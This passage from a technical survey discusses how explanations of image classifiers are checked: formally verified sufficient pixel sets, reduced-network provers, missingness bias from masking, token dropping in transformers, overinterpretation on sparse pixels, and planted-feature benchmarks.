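Formal verification replaces samples with a proof. A program called a prover, or verifier, receives the network, the image, the visible pixels and the range of values each hidden pixel may take. It tries to prove that the label stays the same for every combination of those values.

A common technique is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a tiny network that has three inputs, with values 0, 1 and 1. The network outputs 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2. If the second and third inputs stay fixed, the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value is between 3 and 5. Calculating ranges through the rest of the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and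 46 to 55 for class 2. The whole range for class 2 is above the range for class 1, so the second and third inputs guarantee the label.

If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The calculated ranges are often wider than the values the network can produce, so the label may still be safe. The prover can split the problem into smaller cases and try again, but in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

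The standard method for finding a minimal explanation starts with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the prover confirms that the label holds for every filling of the free pixels, the pixel stays free. If it finds a filling that changes the label, the pixel is fixed again and kept in the explanation. One pass proves full minimality because, as in OPTIMUS-Prime, fixing more pixels never invalidates the guarantee, even if the classifier itself isn't monotone.

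This takes one query per pixel, or 784 for a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection, and each query can be slow.

### Proving it on a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues save time by running most of the queries on a reduced copy of the network. They merge hidden units that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error this causes. If a set of pixels guarantees the label on the reduced network, it also does so on the original. For each pixel, the method works as follows:

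1. Try to free the pixel on a heavily reduced network. If the proof succeeds, the pixel stays free.
2. If it fails, take a filling that seems to change the label and run the original network on it. If the label really changes, the pixel belongs to the explanation.
3. If the label doesn't change, the reduction caused the failure. Split some of the merged units and try again.

In the tiny example, the third input alone is sufficient, but the proof fails if all three hidden units are merged, because the ranges become 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, which overlap. Merging only two of the units gives 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which do not overlap, so the proof succeeds.

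Bassan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the average time per image, and the average size of the explanation under a time limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Images | Time, original network | Time, reduced networks | Saving | Pixels, original network | Pixels, reduced networks |
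|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 502 | 231 |

Both methods reach the same explanation if they have unlimited time. With a time limit, the faster one has freed more pixels when it stops. Even so, explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours, and the explanation of a digit contained a quarter of the image's pixels.

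They also used the prover to check explanations from two methods that offer no proof: Anchors, which tests candidate sets on random samples, and the sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues. At most 25% of the explanations were provably sufficient on any of the three collections, and on CIFAR-10 the shares were 3% and 0%. The explanations could still meet their own methods' standards. Carter and colleagues, for example, fill hidden features with average values and promise nothing about other fillings. But the results show that passing with one filling is weak evidence that an explanation will pass with others.

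### How large can the network be?

Progress since then has come partly from accepting that provers sometimes fail. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that practical provers have to stop after a time limit, and that the standard method then includes the undecided pixel in the explanation. On a large network this happens so often that the explanation covers much of the image.

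The FaVeX method divides the pixels into three groups. The first group is proved safe to vary. For each pixel in the second, FaVeX has found a filling that changes the label. The third group is undecided. FaVeX lets undecided pixels vary while it tests the remaining ones, which makes it easier to find fillings that change the label. Keeping the second and third groups fixed still guarantees the label, but a reader can concentrate on the second, which is often small. FaVeX produced a readable explanation of a digit for a network with about 230,000 non-linear units. Earlier methods that required a definite answer for every pixel had trouble beyond networks with tens of such units or very small inputs.

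*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Relying on separate tests of each pixel would be risky, because two pixels may each be irrelevant alone but change the label together. FAME therefore calculates how much each pixel could help a rival class in the worst case and adds up these amounts. Suppose the predicted class has a guaranteed lead of 1.0, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The method can free the first two together, since they reduce the lead by at most 0.7. It can't free all three in one batch, because their total of 1.3 exceeds the lead.

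Boumazouza and colleagues used this approach to produce the first formal explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The guarantee of sufficiency is sound, but the sets may be larger than necessary because the worst-case amounts are only upper limits. A second stage searches for real label changes to estimate the excess.

Finding a provably smallest explanation is even harder. According to Bassan and colleagues, it can take exponentially many queries for ordinary networks. For additive networks, a first stage sorts the inputs by their worst-case effect, and a binary search then finds how many of the least important ones can vary freely. The number of queries in that search grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 784 inputs take about ten queries.

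Nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a standard ImageNet classifier like ResNet50 or Swin-T with large parts of the photograph hidden. An ImageNet classifier usually receives 50,176 pixels, compared with 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. The main obstacle is the number of pixels that can vary at once. With seven patches of a 7 by 7 grid visible, about 43,000 pixels can vary, and the ranges become too wide to be useful. The number of queries is a smaller problem, since the grid would need only 49. Boumazouza and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that even networks trained for robustness may be provably safe on ImageNet only when a few pixels vary.

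### The permitted range matters as much as the proof

Most of these proofs let a hidden pixel's value change only by a limited amount. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used a limit of 0.25 for the digit they explained, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white pixel can therefore darken to 0.75 but can't turn black, so the "hidden" part of the digit may still be clearly visible.

If the limit is 0, no pixel can change and the empty set is sufficient. If it is 1, every pixel outside the set can take any value, and the result is an abductive explanation in the full sense. A set that is sufficient for one limit is also sufficient for any smaller one, but it may no longer be minimal. The size of a formally verified explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless the limit is also given.

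Unlike an occlusion test, a proof with a small limit establishes which pixels have to stay exactly as they are when the others change slightly. The 127 runs on a fixed baseline guarantee less than such a proof, but they are more useful for comparing how networks build up confidence from partial images.

### Planting the right answer

All of these checks compare an explanation with the classifier's own output. They don't show whether a search finds everything the classifier uses, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary network uses. Researchers therefore plant evidence so that they know in advance what the classifier should depend on.

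*AttributionLab* (2023) tests heatmap methods on artificial images. Each image contains four coloured patches on a dark background, and the correct class is the colour with the most pixels. The output for a colour rises by 1 with each pixel of that colour, so each pixel of the winning colour should score +1, each pixel of another colour −1, and each background pixel 0. Three methods came close to the best possible result.

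*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses ResNet50 and VGG19 with a planted "trojan", a small patch that makes the network give a class chosen by the attacker. It compares heatmaps from 16 methods with the patch's true location. It also tests a simple edge detector that ignores the network, so a method that can't beat it probably reveals nothing about the network. The test would be even clearer for a search for sufficient explanations, because the patch shown alone should produce the attacker's class if it works without the rest of the photograph.

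Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) warns that a network may not pick up a feature that looks obvious to people. It therefore sets up the data so that nothing outside a known region can account for the network's accuracy. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, use a weaker requirement. They compare pairs of models in which one should rely on a feature more than the other. They found that some heatmap methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

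Chockler and colleagues tested explanations by covering parts of ImageNet photographs without changing ResNet50's label. A good explanation should therefore lie outside the covered area. On average, 97% of ReX's explanation did, compared with 85% to 92% for eight other tools. The lower figures may be no better than chance, depending on how much of each photograph was covered.

Nobody seems to have tested whether survivor counts can tell compositional from disjunctive use in image classifiers built to combine evidence in a known way. Existing work covers only parts of the problem. The colour-counting task is purely additive, and Schwenke and Atzmueller used artificial AND and OR rules to test heatmaps, not survivor counts. Jiang and colleagues' retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T come closest to a controlled experiment, but nobody knows how those networks should combine evidence.

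Such a test would be fairly simple to build. Each image could contain two symbols, each large enough to cover several patches. One group of networks would learn to recognise a class from either symbol, a second group only from both together, and a third from the total number of visible symbol pieces. Networks in the first group should have two small explanations. Those in the other two groups should have one large explanation, with few survivors in the second group and many in the third. Before counting, one would have to check each network on images with only one symbol, because a network trained on the "either" rule might have learned to look for just one of the two symbols.

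Training each group with both batch and layer normalisation would make the test even more useful. If two networks were known to have learned the same rule but had very different survivor counts, the counts would be measuring how normalisation responds to masked images.

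## What does a verified explanation leave unknown?

A mask can pass every check with a fixed baseline image and still reveal little about how the classifier handles the intact photograph. The checks show how the classifier responds to a picture that is mostly blur or black, and its training data probably contained almost no such pictures. To apply the results to the intact photograph, we have to assume that the classifier treats the visible parts the same way in both pictures.

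### How networks respond to the cover itself

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, using 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or in order of importance. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black. For a small vision transformer, they dropped each removed square's token, the list of numbers that represents the square inside the network. Self-attention works with any number of tokens, so the transformer can run on the remaining ones without anything replacing the missing squares.

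With half of the squares removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Once a quarter of an image was black, when ResNet-50's prediction changed, the new one usually had little to do with the image's content. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least important squares were removed first, so a loss of evidence can't be the main reason for the changes. Jain and colleagues call this distortion "missingness bias".

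The bias can make an explanation method almost useless. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight colours for the hidden squares, and the explanations for different colours agreed with each other little more than random explanations would. Blacking out the squares that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions about as fast as blacking out random squares.

Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out largely fixed the problem, while similar retraining hardly changed the transformer. But an explanation of the retrained network's predictions may not apply to the original network.

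The shape of the cover can also help a mask pass. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a black cover shaped like sunglasses, whose outline is evidence for the class the cover is supposed to hide. Rectangular covers may have a similar effect for classes such as "crate" or "crossword puzzle".

### One mask for two families

Jiang and colleagues used gentler masks for most of their comparison, with blur instead of black and patches four times as large in area. When Jain and colleagues tried blur, the bias in ResNets was smaller but still present. The ResNets could also roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over, although the blur was fairly light. Changing the patch size made little difference until the patches were very large.

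The same cover therefore affects the two families differently. Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out squares instead of dropped tokens, and it still had much less bias than ResNet-50. When ResNet-50 loses confidence as patches are removed from an explanation, the growing covered area may cause part of the drop. Its low count of surviving sub-explanations would then make it seem more dependent on complete sets of patches than it is.

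Confidence also drops sharply in tests without any masking. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) trained convolutional networks to classify small photographs from their most informative square piece. They used a separate network for each of 16 piece sizes, from 32 pixels across down to 2, and enlarged every piece to the same size, so there was no hidden area to fill. For 3,492 of 5,000 test images, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between one size and the next. Differences between the separately trained networks may explain some of that fall, but a reaction to black or blurred areas can't.

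It would be fairer to remove parts of the image in the same neutral way for both families, but no such method exists. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) notes that dropping tokens works only for transformers. The closest counterpart for convolutional networks is probably the "layer masking" in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, which depends less on the shape of the mask than black or grey covers do. Comparing layer masking in one family with token dropping in the other would still mix differences between networks with differences between methods. It would be more useful to count Swin's or DeiT's survivors twice, once with blur and once with dropped tokens, to see how much the blur affects the count. Swin would need some adaptation because it computes attention within fixed windows.

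Recent results suggest that the problem extends beyond ImageNet. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares four small networks on industrial inspection images. Removing the top 10% of pixels in a heatmap lowered average confidence by 0.49 for a vision transformer, but by only 0.05 to 0.14 for two convolutional networks and a Swin transformer. In a separate test on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, the vision transformer's deletion and insertion scores still differed clearly from those of the other three, so differences in accuracy probably don't explain the gap. The vision transformer might have better heatmaps, or it might react differently to missing pixels.

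### Is dropping tokens neutral?

*SpurLens* (2025) extends token dropping to models that answer questions about images, such as Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four, so the smallest area the method can remove is 28 by 28 pixels.

Transformers still need it, because they can show missingness bias when black squares replace parts of the image. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant areas, the model's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

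But dropping tokens isn't always neutral either. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, removed about 90% of the image tokens halfway through several transformers, using 1,000 random selections for each ImageNet photograph. DINOv3 kept its original label in 49% of cases. It also has five extra tokens that collect information about the whole image and don't correspond to any one part of it. Removing those as well reduced the figure to 4%.

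SigLIP 2, a transformer trained on images and captions, has no extra tokens and stores this kind of information in a few of its image tokens, often ones that show background. It kept its label in 9% of cases. Protecting the five image tokens with the largest values raised this to 37%, while protecting five random ones raised it to 12%. A prediction can therefore change because the network has lost the tokens it uses for storage, even if the removed part of the picture was irrelevant.

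This explanation applies to tokens removed midway. Jain and colleagues dropped them at the input, where each token contains only its own square of the image. SigLIP 2 also did badly when tokens were dropped at the input, keeping its label in less than 3% of cases even with five tokens protected. Of the eight models that Wyatt and colleagues tested, it was the only one without extra tokens and the only one with such erratic results. Anyone using token dropping on a new transformer should first check how the model responds.

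### Tiny sets of pixels that look meaningless

Missingness bias mostly makes a network fail on masked images. In 2020, Carter and colleagues reported almost the opposite problem, which they called "overinterpretation", where a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

Backward selection on three convolutional networks found sets of pixels that gave at least 99% confidence when the average colour replaced the rest. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels and belong to ten classes, and the sets covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image on average. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, with a threshold of 90%, the average was 9%, ranging from 1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many of the selected pixels lay near the borders of the photographs. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and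 the table, and for a traffic light, in the sky. A vision transformer gave similar-looking results in a few examples.

Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, about 51 per image, and measured accuracy.

| Network | Full images | 5% by backward selection | 5% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
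| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who looked at 100 of these sparse images got 19% right, where guessing would give 10%. They got 40% right with 30% of the pixels visible, and 68% right with half visible. They had no practice with such images, so their scores may understate what people could learn to recognise.

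### A flawed classifier or an artefact?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned real statistical patterns in the data that people don't notice. If so, the masks are faithful explanations of flawed classifiers. Alternatively, the search may have found odd pictures that one network happens to respond to strongly. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search guided by the network's own output has many chances to find such a picture.

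The main evidence that the selected pixels contain real patterns is that new networks can learn from them. Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on images reduced to the selected 5% of pixels, then tested them on test images reduced the same way. They also tried pixels selected with a different type of network.

| Pixels selected with | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
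| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| No selection (full images) | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy is almost as high as on full images, but it depends on which network selected the pixels and very little on which network was trained on them. A new ResNet20 is more accurate with ResNet18's pixels (94.9%) than with full images (92.5%). This is probably because ResNet18 selected the pixels in the test images to support its own predictions, so the selection itself may reveal those predictions.

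*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained together with a classifier can leak the class in this way, through the position of a single visible feature. Carter and colleagues didn't train their selection to do this, so that result is a worst case. But *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports significant leaks through the shape of the mask for popular heatmap methods on real data. A simple test would be to train a network on only the positions of the selected pixels, shown as white dots on black. If it classified the test images well, the success of the new networks would be weak evidence that the colours of those pixels matter.

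The ImageNet results are also less striking than they seem. A new Inception v3 trained on the selected 10% of pixels reached 71% accuracy, but one trained on a random 10% reached 65%. A tenth of the pixels is almost 9,000, about as many as in a 95 by 95 image, so a random selection still contains a coarse version of the photograph. The original Inception v3, trained on full photographs, showed extreme missingness bias. It classified only 0.75% of the random selections correctly, although they contained enough evidence for a new network to classify most of them.

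The selected pixels also transfer poorly between trained networks. ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 95% accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached only 26% on them. Carter and colleagues see this as a sign that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns some of them. The search may instead exploit the quirks of one network, which would explain the result at least as easily. New networks trained on the selected pixels also did badly on full images, with 21% to 42% accuracy. However, full images are as far from their training data as masked images are from an ordinary network's, so this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

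Pasting the selected pixels into photographs of other classes would be more informative. If they raise the probability of their original class in many ordinary surroundings, the network probably responds to them in ordinary photographs too. If they work only on a plain background, an artefact of that background is the better explanation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids artificial backgrounds by planting a feature in a photograph and then restoring parts of the clean original. This requires a clean version of the photograph, which doesn't exist for evidence that nobody planted.

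Carter and colleagues have shown that these networks give confident answers on tiny sets of pixels, but not that the networks rely on the same pixels in full images. This is less of a concern with a 7 by 7 grid of patches, because a search has far fewer choices and each patch shows a connected piece of the photograph.

### The tennis player's shorts

An explanation made of connected regions can reveal errors that are easier to interpret. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "tennis racket". MultEX found three small regions, each of which is enough for ResNet50 to give this label when a single colour covers the rest of the image. Two include part of the racket, and ResNet50's confidence for each is about 0.23. The third shows only part of the player's shorts, and the confidence is 0.25.

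An accuracy test would count this photograph as correct. A tool that returned only one explanation might have shown part of the racket and raised no suspicion. The shorts suggest that ResNet50 has learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, perhaps because many of its training photographs of rackets also showed players. If so, it may also predict a racket when a player isn't holding one, which is easy to test.

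At a confidence of 0.25, the classifier still gives three quarters of the probability to other classes. A lead of 0.02 is too small to show that the shorts are better evidence than the racket. The region passes the top-label test, but it would fail the ratio test if the confidence on the full photograph were above about 0.28.

### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Even if the shorts are real evidence, the mask doesn't show what about them matters. It could be the white cloth, the folds, the bare leg next to them or the outline of the visible area. A mask hides or shows all of these together.

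*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes the same difficulty using a cat as an example. The cat's body and striped pattern cover largely the same region, so masking may not reveal which of them the classifier uses. Some cues, such as the overall colour of the light, are not confined to a particular region.

To separate such properties, an experimenter has to keep the region and change one thing about it. For the tennis player, that could mean recolouring the shorts or smoothing out the folds. Each edit may introduce its own artefacts, but a series of edits can rule out explanations that a mask can't.

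### Enough alone, but does the network use it?

A region that is sufficient on its own may not affect the network's decision on the full photograph. Suppose two networks both label the tennis photograph "tennis racket", with these invented confidences.

| Visible part | Adds up racket and shorts | Uses the shorts only as a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shorts only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
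| Everything except the racket | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everything except the shorts | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Showing the shorts alone gives the same result for both networks. Only hiding them in the otherwise complete photograph tells the two apart.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use this kind of test in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They drop one of a transformer's 196 tokens at a time and record how far the confidence falls. They divide the average fall for tokens outside a box around the labelled object by the average for tokens inside it. If the averages are 0.006 outside and 0.004 inside, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests the network depends more on the surroundings. Transformers with the same architecture but different training relied on the surroundings to very different degrees. For some ImageNet classes, several models depended strongly on cues such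 as watermarks or the background.

This test gives better evidence about ordinary use than a sufficient mask does, because almost the whole photograph stays visible. But like every test that removes one thing at a time, it misses alternatives.

A stricter definition of sufficiency doesn't solve this problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient whatever else becomes visible, which rules out sets like the one in the ladybug photograph. But in the photograph with two goldfinches, each bird could be super sufficient for a network that accepts either, so the definition doesn't show which one the network used.

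Inputs and outputs alone may not be enough to determine whether a network evaluates both birds in the full photograph. One network might stop searching once it detects the upper bird, while another scores both and takes the higher score. The two could give identical outputs for every mask. Telling them apart would require measuring or changing values inside the network while it processes the full photograph.
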